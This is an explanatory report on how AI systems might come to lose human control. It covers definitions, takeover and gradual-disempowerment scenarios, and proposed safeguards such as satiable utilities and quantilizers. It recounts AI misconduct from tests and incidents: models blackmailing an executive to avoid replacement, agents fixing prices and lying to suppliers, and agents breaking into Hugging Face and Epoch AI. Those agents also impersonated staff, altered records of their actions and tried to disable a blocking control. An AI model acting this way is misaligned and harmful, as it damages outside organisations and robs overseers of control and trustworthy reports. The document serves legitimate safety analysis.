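An agent must also keep the power it gains. A coding test ends once the program works, and no one tries to undo the agent's success afterward. An agent that stole $10 million would have to move, hide and spend the money while banks and police looked for it. A time horizon of 16 hours, or even 16 weeks, does not measure how well an agent would do against determined opponents.

None of this rules out agents gaining lasting power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems could not sustain the autonomous work that loss of control would require, but it appeared in February, before much of the year's progress.

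### From an incident to a lasting loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control".

Other official texts set a lower bar for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That loss could be temporary. Stix and colleagues quote a bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

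Suppose the company agent exceeds its spending limit, and its owners cancel its bank card the same afternoon. This would count as loss of control under the bill. It would count under the European code only if the owners could no longer rely on their ability to direct the agent. It would not count under the 2026 report's definition, because the owners regained control with a phone call.

Stix and colleagues try to bring some order to this by placing events on two scales, severity and persistence. They distinguish three degrees:

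- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but not impossible;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The bank card case is a deviation. If the agent had instead spread to thousands of computers and disrupted a country's payments for months, that could be a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain, so their scheme has no obvious place for a future in which people survive but never regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes such futures. It separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and counts the permanent marginalisation of humanity among the impossible cases.

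Even enormous damage need not be permanent. Carlsmith's 2021 argument has separate premises for AI systems seeking power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage and for this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. An outcome that people could reverse only at great expense would meet the official definition of loss of control but not the CONTROL premise, which requires that people cannot reverse the result.

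An agent's ability to copy itself is one reason an incident might become irreversible. If the agent runs on a single rented server, its owners can stop it by cancelling the contract. But suppose it has spread to 1,000 servers under false names, and investigators have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy. They can expect to miss about ten, and the chance of finding every copy is 0.004%. If any copy they missed could replicate, they would have to start again.

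### Decisive advantage and global vulnerability

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Whether an agent has one depends on its opponents as well as on the agent itself. A system that could defeat every government of 2026 might have no chance against governments with AI systems almost as good as itself. An agent could also have the advantage and never use it, since having it requires the ability to dominate but not the desire to.

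Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI abilities increased very quickly. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and the agent's own developer might be using them to monitor it and strengthen computer security. Other developers would have powerful systems too. It is also unclear how much better one superintelligence would be than a large number of fast, easily copied AIs that were only somewhat cleverer than people.

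Relying on those weaker AIs creates a different danger, which Carlsmith calls global vulnerability. Humanity then keeps its power only because people restrict what AIs can do, or because the AIs choose not to seek power even though they might gain it. He contrasts this with local vulnerability, where a failure would be limited. For example, an AI might be able to manipulate its training to keep its present goals, but be unable to escape or take over the world.

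Global vulnerability doesn't require any one AI to be strong enough to take over alone. Suppose an AI made by one company could take over only with help from an AI made by another, and each has a 10% chance of being willing. If the chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are willing. If the companies use such similar methods that either both AIs are willing or neither is, the chance is 10%. Carlsmith points out that this sort of correlation could exist between AIs from different companies as well as between copies of the same AI.

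People might lose control of AIs even if the AIs don't cooperate. If separate systems ran a country's police, banks and power stations, and each stopped taking orders for reasons of its own, people would lose control of all three with no conspiracy to discover.

Carlsmith thinks a single AI with a decisive advantage may well be avoidable, but he expects the default path to superintelligent agents to lead to some kind of global vulnerability. Assigning checking tasks to systems with no long-term goals could reduce that vulnerability. An AI can look for hidden flaws in code, for instance, without caring what happens next year.

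Stix and colleagues describe a similar "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AIs have, or could get, enough access, resources and capability to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. They add that the trigger could be a malfunction rather than a bad goal, so this state would remain precarious even if developers learned to give AIs exactly the goals they intended.

### Reasons to expect people to keep control

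In the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, LeCun argued that machines are physically vulnerable and that specialised AI police could defeat a rogue system. An agent needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people supply nearly all of them. If 5% of its remaining servers failed every year and nobody replaced them, it would lose half of them in about 13 years. Without people to run the power stations, it might fail much sooner.

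This dependence gives an agent a strong reason not to kill the people who maintain it, at least until robots can replace them, but it is a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. Governments and employers depend on workers without taking orders from them, and an agent that paid good wages, as Good's machine recommended, might find plenty of people willing to work for it. People could use the agent's dependence against it only if they knew what it was doing and enough of them were willing to stop work together.

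Physical work also takes time. If a plan needs one year of design and three years of construction, an agent that can do the design instantly still needs three years. During that time, somebody might notice the building sites. The need for construction would slow down an agent that had to build its own factories much more than one that could buy existing factories or take them over through their computers.

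LeCun's AI police might work well where defence is easier than attack, or where a defender has a much simpler job than the agent it watches. But they would have to be capable enough and side with people when it mattered. If they were ambitious agents themselves, people would become vulnerable to the AIs meant to protect them.

Agents may also take much longer to reach dangerous levels of capability than the trends suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is much messier. He finds that from June to October, the length of the research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results predicted.

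METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigators estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the research, but the investigators saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

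This doesn't refute Naam, because he warns against taking a faster rise in benchmark scores at face value. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The disagreement matters because it concerns how long people have to prepare. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027, and advises people to prepare both for that and for much slower progress. If Naam is right, there will be more time to improve safeguards, but slow progress could still end in the same vulnerability.

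### Losing influence without an ambitious AI

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. As AI systems replace workers, artists and officials, that dependence disappears. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less and less effect.

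Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A long general strike would ruin it, so ministers have to listen to workers. If AI systems later do most of the work and taxes on wages bring in only 5%, ministers could ignore the strike. This could happen even if every AI involved had a modest goal, such as processing invoices, and obeyed its owner perfectly.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need many employees could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. Competition makes these losses hard to reverse, since a country that kept people in their jobs might fall behind its rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and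 economic decisions.

Some evidence suggests that people become dependent on AI in small ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These studies concern skill and attention, so they are only weak evidence about whether whole societies would give up power.

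People don't necessarily lose their influence when the economy stops needing their labour. Retired people keep their votes, property and pensions, although most no longer work. But their position is secure partly because the working population includes their children and expects to retire one day. People who depended on an economy run by AI would need some other protection.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and focuses on the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both, and adds that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems, either out of malice or because they had become attached to an AI and thought it wrong to restrict it.

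Ambition is therefore only one route to loss of control, and it could combine with the others. Today an ambitious agent would have to take power stations, banks and courts from the people who run them. If people had already handed these over to AI systems and forgotten how to do the work themselves, an ambitious agent among those systems might take control simply by refusing orders.

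## What tests and incidents show about present systems

An agent that refuses an order or steals a password may have ambitions of its own, or it may have misunderstood its instructions or imitated a machine in a story. To judge whether ambition is involved, we need to know what the agent gained, what it gave up, and what its instructions had suggested.

Suppose a company asks an agent to balance its accounts, and the agent comes across an administrator's password. Four observations would count as evidence of ambition:

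- It seeks power beyond the task, for example by keeping the password after it has balanced the accounts.
- It does so across tasks, and also collects passwords when its job is to translate a leaflet.
- It accepts a cost, such as leaving some accounts unfinished while it hunts for the password.
- Nobody prompted it. Its instructions don't mention survival, replacement or doing whatever it takes.

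Any one of these conditions could have an innocent explanation. An agent might keep a password out of carelessness, or collect passwords everywhere because its training rewarded thoroughness. An innocent explanation would be much less plausible for an agent that met all four.

An agent that meets none of them can still be dangerous. If it takes the password only because it can't balance the accounts otherwise, it has done what the POWER premise predicts, to pursue a goal that somebody gave it. Evidence for POWER is therefore easier to find than evidence that agents have far-reaching goals of their own.

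### Fighting over apples

Machines learned to attack rivals well before anyone built agents from language models. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a video game called Gathering. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player from the game for a while. Neither player received a reward for this, so the only reason to attack was to collect apples without competition.

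After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam more often when apples grew back slowly and a defeated rival stayed away for a long time than when apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned.

Agents that gave more weight to the future were more aggressive, because the benefit of an attack comes only later. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to chase a rival and gets three extra apples 50 steps later. With a discount rate of 0.99 per step, the standard setting in the experiment, those three apples are worth 3 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.8 now, so the attack is worthwhile. With a rate of 0.97, they are worth about 0.65, so it isn't. When apples were extremely abundant, even agents that gave the future more weight left each other alone, since neither could pick the apples as fast as they grew.

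Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, but they cooperated more in a second game that Leibo and colleagues tested, Wolfpack. In that game, two wolves hunted the same prey and earned more if both were nearby when one caught it. In each game, the larger networks were better at learning the harder skill, which was aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in the first game and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

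Gathering clearly demonstrates the RIVALRY premise, because the agents became hostile without being rewarded for hostility. However, the researchers supplied the weapon, and the agents couldn't trade, make agreements or call the police. Leibo and colleagues also say that their model covers only habitual behaviour, not deliberate planning. The game could not show whether an agent wanted power for any purpose besides getting apples.

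### Language models short of energy

Language models learn habits from human writing, so they might fight over resources without being trained in a game. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a simulated world. Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid, spent energy on every step and died when it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but told them that they could die and listed killing as an option.

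In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran it both with the standard instructions and with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version, while in the other the agent had to cross poison and the instructions warned that it would soon die if it stepped there.

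| Model | Trials with an attack, standard instructions | Trials with an attack, "game" instructions | Trials in which it went for the treasure despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
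| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spread of the results also fits six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials, and its 17% one in six. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

GPT-4o was less aggressive when survival became part of a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct, but the drop could also occur if the model were fitting its behaviour to the kind of story it seemed to be in. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with or without the game, which fits a stable tendency better, but the evidence is only three attacks out of six under each set of instructions.

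The poison test is more informative because an agent that stayed back gave up its assigned task. On the safe path, seven of the eight models always went for the treasure. With poison in the way, four of the eight did so only a third of the time. Another possible explanation is that the agents expected to die before reaching the treasure and, like the robot that fetches coffee, had to stay alive to complete their task.

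The results also don't support a simple link between ability and self-preservation. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers class among the larger models, always went for the treasure, and two of the three never attacked anyone.

In a gentler version of the world, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled near their food once they had plenty of energy, as an agent with a satiable goal would. Agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring, even though moving used twice as much energy as staying put. Tests for ambition should include checks for this sort of persistence after every obvious need is met, although exploring is not the same as seizing power. Masumori's later OpenLife experiment, by contrast, recorded no attempts to seize resources.

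### Blackmail at a fictional company

The blackmailing email assistant that Boudry dismissed as role-play comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

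The researchers also tested the possible causes separately. One version kept the planned replacement but removed any conflict between the company's goals and the model's. Another kept the conflict but removed the threat of replacement. Either the threat or the conflict alone was enough to make some models act harmfully. Blackmail over replacement alone is hard to explain as loyalty to an assigned goal, because a successor with the same goal would pursue it just as well. It suggests that the models either have some wish to continue or are imitating fictional machines that do.

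The study contains evidence both for and against the objection that the model was only role-playing. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in less than 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. We would expect the reverse if the model had been playing along with an obvious fiction. However, the scenario was arranged much as a novelist might arrange it, with a threat, a deadline and a damaging secret in the same inbox, and few ways besides blackmail to prevent the replacement.

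*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, also from 2025, looked for instrumental goals such as self-replication in a range of tasks. Its best-known example is a model that turned to self-replication when asked to make money. The example illustrates what an assigned ambition can lead to, but doesn't show that the model had any ambition of its own.

### Price-fixing by vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests newer models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, in which they negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. TechFeed reports that each business starts with $500 and that only the final bank balance counts. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score is an average over five runs. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

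In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 when it ran a business alone, and Futurism reports that it formed a cartel when it faced competitors. Its successor Claude Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned such tactics, but they returned in Claude Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competing distributor. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

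A simulated vending contest in July between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 involved both collusion and betrayal. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. (Vending Times gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but according to TechFeed that is its average from running a business alone.) The agents knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which.

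Andon Labs fairly calls some of Fable 5's behaviour "power-seeking", because the model tried to weaken a rival by controlling its supplies. But that control served the task, since the agents were scored on their bank balance. Human shopkeepers fix prices to make money too. These results are good evidence that an open-ended goal and a set of competitors can produce the behaviour that the POWER and RIVALRY premises predict, but weak evidence of any wider ambition.

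Deceit faded in Opus 4.8 and returned in Fable 5, which suggests that it does not come automatically with greater ability. Something in how Anthropic trained the models probably made the difference, so developers can reduce the behaviour and can also bring it back unintentionally.

A simple variation of the test could distinguish ambition from the pursuit of a high score. Andon Labs could tell an agent that money above $5,000 would not count. An agent that cared only about its score would have no reason to keep fixing prices after reaching that amount.

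### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking a real organisation. OpenAI invited outside investigators, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine it. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

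The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a particular weakness to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the test's creators estimate 30–40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the weakness isn't serious enough to let anyone reach the data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises.

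OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them, most of which had been given impossible exercises, discovered they could leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any exercise. But they believed an automatic grader would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness.

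No such marker existed. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the marker, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the marker worked, not to steal answers.

#### What the agents were after

In some ways, the agents behaved as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, used other people's credentials, built shared tools and recruited helpers, all of which would have been useful for many purposes. Yet the agents repeatedly referred to the marker in their recorded reasoning. At least 96 of about 1,300 agents altered records of their own actions, but even then, in every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to deceive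 the marker, not people.

The agents also showed little interest in their own survival. The agent that started the message board eventually met another with the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget. It sent the newcomer its notes so that the newcomer could take over the research, and didn't try to extend its own run. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of agents. This fits Bostrom's remark that an agent needn't preserve itself as long as something with the same goal carries on.

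Carlsmith's framework helps explain why impossible exercises mattered so much. Suppose passing is worth 100 to an agent, cheating has a 20% chance of success, and the agent's inhibition and aversion to failure are both 10. By the formula used earlier, cheating is worth 0.2 × (100 − 10) − 0.8 × 10 = 10. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing honestly, honest work is worth 50, so it works honestly. If the exercise is impossible, honest work is worth 0, so an agent with the same values cheats.

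The agents cheated even though they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. A few refused. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader cites one agent that called another's activity malicious and took no part. The high rate among agents on the board does not apply to all agents. Even if OpenAI started only 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total, and most of the others may never have found the board.

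#### Helping the group at a cost

The agents' help for one another is the behaviour hardest to explain as devotion to an assigned task, because an agent that cared only about its own mark would have had no reason to help. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. Others set up devices that would send information back to the group after their own runs had ended.

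The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks. Recruiters sought out agents that had little time left, or that believed the marker would fail them anyway. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. Arent writes, in notes on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the agents also reasoned that a shared solution would save everyone time. Still, loyalty to other agents, whether or not it comes from ambition, could matter a great deal in a system that relies on some AIs to monitor others.

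The investigation leaves important gaps. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't question. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it. The agents made errors that took time to discover. The investigators did not examine whether the attackers would have done something worse, or how training had produced their behaviour. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says that she personally sees the attack as a major warning shot, and that it might be the last one people get.

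### Other incidents in 2026

The attack was one of several. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that it or its partners had set up wrongly. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that these occurred in cyber tests that gave the agents a lot of freedom and involved real outside systems. In one case, an agent pressured a software maintainer, which shows that an agent lacking technical access can try to get it through people.

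In September, the public learned that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a national healthcare database in Australia during research, as ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that often exceeds its authority is unsafe to release whatever its motive, so we can't infer from the decision whether OpenAI found signs of ambition.

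Some out-of-scope actions have nothing to do with power. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The free data might have been useful to an agent, but it is hard to see what any agent could gain from a false murder tip. Counting every broken rule as power-seeking would greatly overestimate how common power-seeking is.

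#### A similar episode with Google's model

The closest thing to a repeat of the July attack involved a different company's model. On 20 October, the safety firm Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents the impossible job of finding the official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The firm says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

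The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the mathematical test, for administrators' credentials. When Epoch AI's staff noticed and opened a channel for the agents to contact them, some agents pretended to be employees. They sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that they also used a shared software store to exchange advice, much as OpenAI's agents had.

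Trajectory Labs then moved the experiment to a copy of the website, but several agents kept looking for ways to reach the real one. In the final stage, the firm cut the agents off from the internet, and some tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block their access. The firm says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. It admits it should have asked for Epoch AI's permission and used stronger protections. It suspended its tests on 2 November.

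This makes it less likely that the July attack was peculiar to one OpenAI model. Agents from two developers responded to impossible jobs by attacking outsiders and setting up a shared message board. But the comparison is imperfect, because an instruction never to give up strongly encourages extreme measures, and agents with internet access could have read about what happened in July.

### Telling the explanations apart

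These results have four possible explanations: the agents were playing a role, the tests were badly designed, the agents were too eager to finish their tasks, or the agents were showing an early form of power-seeking. More than one explanation can be true of the same agent.

The role-play explanation fits the laboratory studies best. One extra sentence may have removed most of GPT-4o's aggression, and the blackmail scenario resembled the plot of a thriller. The explanation is weaker for the false murder tip and the hacked healthcare database, which don't seem to have involved a story about a threatened machine. Its defenders could reply that any agent asked to break into a program is already playing an intruder, and stays in that role when it moves on to other systems. That may be true, but Hugging Face still had to repair its systems.

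Faulty test design clearly contributed to what happened in July and October, because impossible exercises gave the agents a reason to cheat and the barriers were too weak to stop them. According to MINT Research, OpenAI's monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running during the test. Some tests also encourage bad behaviour on purpose. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that the testing company Irregular typically tells a model to do whatever it takes to achieve its goal, and sometimes gives it an impossible task to see which methods it will try.

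A badly designed test can give an agent the opportunity to misbehave, but it doesn't explain why the agent took it. A person given an impossible exam question can leave it blank. Ordinary work also contains impossible tasks and security gaps, so agents that behave well only in the absence of both would not be safe to employ. The Algorithmic Bridge traces the July attack back to 8 May, when an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was impossible by accident. If that account is right, the behaviour began in office work and later spread to hacking exercises.

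Excessive zeal explains the incidents best. It accounts for why impossible tasks were so often involved, why the agents worried about a marker, and why one of them handed over its work when its time was running out. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that such a system optimises for completing the task and doesn't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. His second point doesn't fit the Hugging Face attackers, which understood the limits and went past them.

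Zeal and power-seeking also overlap. The Hugging Face attackers sought credentials, access and allies because these seemed useful for passing a test. That is power-seeking in the sense of the POWER premise, and it has already happened outside the laboratory. None of the evidence shows agents that value power for its own sake, rather than for a task. The following changes to a test would help reveal whether any do.

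| Change to the test | Agent playing a role | Agent eager to finish its task | Agent that values power in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cues such as a planned replacement | Behaves very differently | Changes little | Changes little |
| Make the task possible | Changes little | Mostly stops breaking rules | Still seeks power |
| Tell the agent it already has full marks | Changes little | Stops | Still seeks power |
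| Offer access that is useless for the task | Depends on the story | Ignores it | Takes it, even at a small cost |

An agent that hid its ambition might pass some of these tests, so good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones, which could be very informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model values power in itself. She estimates that an attack like the one in July would be 90% likely from such a model and 60% likely from one that was merely overzealous. After the attack, she should raise her estimate only to about 14%, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) ≈ 0.14. If she learns instead that the model kept collecting passwords after it had full marks, which she considers 50% likely if it values power and 2% likely if it doesn't, her estimate should rise to about 74%.

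METR has called for investigations after every serious incident to find out whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Companies usually publish too little about incidents for outside researchers to know exactly which model to test. The company Manifold Security has compiled a list of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them and the exact model and version in only 12%.

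## Agents with less ambition or fewer means

An agent that stops breaking rules once it has full marks is much easier to manage than one that keeps collecting passwords. Designers could try to build the first kind deliberately, build systems with no goals of their own, or keep agents away from money and servers. The first two approaches limit an agent's ambition and the third limits its means. Most of them make an agent less useful in some way.

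### When 3 units are almost as good as 1,000

Suppose an agent gets a utility of

1 − e^(−r)

from r units of resources, where e ≈ 2.718. One unit is worth 0.632 and three are worth 0.950, but no amount is worth more than 1. By doing its job, the agent is sure of 3 units. If it tries to seize power, it has a 90% chance of 1,000 units and a 10% chance of nothing, which is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.900. It does better to keep its job.

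An agent whose utility equals its number of units would compare 3 with 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and make the attempt. It would do so even with a 1% chance of success, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 is still more than 3.

The satiable agent is safe only while its chance of a successful takeover is below 95%. At 96%, the attempt is worth 0.960, so this agent makes it too. Guaranteeing it 4.6 units would raise the threshold to 99%. But if it were certain to succeed and had no inhibitions, it would still do slightly better by taking over and getting 1,000 units than by accepting 4.6. The calculation also assumes that all its preferences are satiable, which Yudkowsky and Soares think unlikely.

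Computer security does more to prevent takeovers when agents are satiable. Suppose better security cut the chance of a successful takeover from 99% to 90%. The agent with unlimited wants would still try, but the one with 3 guaranteed units would no longer try.

### Giving agents what they want, if it is cheap

Redwood Research proposes that developers use this effect on purpose. Training may leave an agent with unintended wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a high score on every task. If the agent can get the score only by cheating, its developers have created a conflict they could have avoided. Redwood Research compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

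Punishment alone could make things worse. In a story by Cotra that Redwood Research retells, developers catch a model called Alex cheating and train it not to. Alex learns to avoid only the cheating they can detect. After several rounds of this training, the developers see no misbehaviour, and Alex eventually takes over to secure its rewards. Alex would have had much less to gain from taking over if it had received nearly the maximum reward for every task in which nobody caught it undermining its developers.

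To find the right payment, developers would offer the agent a choice. It can have a guaranteed payment, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the agent is roughly indifferent, and then keep paying that amount as long as it appears to cooperate. An agent with only cheap wants should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds

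0.99 × its confidence that the developers will keep paying

If it is 90% confident, the threshold is 89%. If it is only 50% confident, the threshold falls to about 50%.

Trust therefore matters as much as the size of the payment. The July attackers could have earned full marks but didn't believe it. Nobody had made them a promise, so their case didn't test the proposal, but it shows how much can go wrong when an agent is mistaken about how its developers will treat it.

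Ambitious preferences are a more serious problem. Redwood Research considers an agent whose motives are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once the developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious ones have more influence over its behaviour. The agent would still dislike getting caught, because it would lose what the developers give it. But developers would need good evidence that it had almost no hidden ambitions before relying on this method.

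An agent that already has most of what it wants might also work less hard. If an agent keeps trying after its code has failed ten times because it wants reward, a satisfied agent might stop sooner. Developers could train the satisfied agent to keep trying, but the training might leave it dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to provide.

There is little evidence yet about how any of this would work. The person who made the proposal tried a version of it twice on Claude Opus 4.6, offering the model a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of some other cheap thing it wanted. In one run the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused to choose. It generally denied having preferences. That might be true, or the model might have learned that admitting to preferences is unwelcome.

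### Shorter horizons and milder choices

Designers could also make an agent care less about the future. If it gives each day 90% of the weight of the day before, a prize of 1,000 units in 60 days is worth 1,000 × 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 1.8 units to it today, so it would rather have 3 units now, even if the prize were certain. If it could win the prize in 30 days, it would value it at about 42 units today, so this safeguard gets weaker as agents get faster.

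This agent would also turn down a large investment in a factory that would take 60 days to pay back. Its owners could do the long-term planning themselves and give it one short job at a time. But short-lived agents can pass a plan on to other agents, as one of the July attackers did when it gave its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget. Redwood Research adds that an agent's short-term preferences may not stay short-term once it has been running for a while.

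In 2016, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit how hard an agent searches, whatever its goal. An ordinary maximiser picks the best plan it can find, however strange. Her "quantilizer" instead starts with plans that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human manager might suggest. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

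A quantilizer that picks at random from the best fraction q of a collection of plans has an expected harm of at most c/q, where c is the average harm across the whole collection. Suppose one in 100,000 of a manager's plans would be catastrophic. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan, even if every catastrophic plan ranks in that tenth.

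With q = 1%, the plans would be better on average, but the limit on the risk would rise to one in 1,000. The quantilizer can't choose a brilliant plan that no manager would suggest. Small risks also add up. An agent that chose a new plan every day for ten years, at a risk of one in 10,000 each time, would have a 31% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰). The method is more suitable for occasional decisions than for running a company, and it needs a safe collection of plans to start from.

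### Agents that do not care how long they run

An agent could keep large ambitions and still be safe to switch off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it harder for anyone else to press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem about such agents. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably make the button harder to press if it prefers what will happen if it keeps running to what will happen if it shuts down, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

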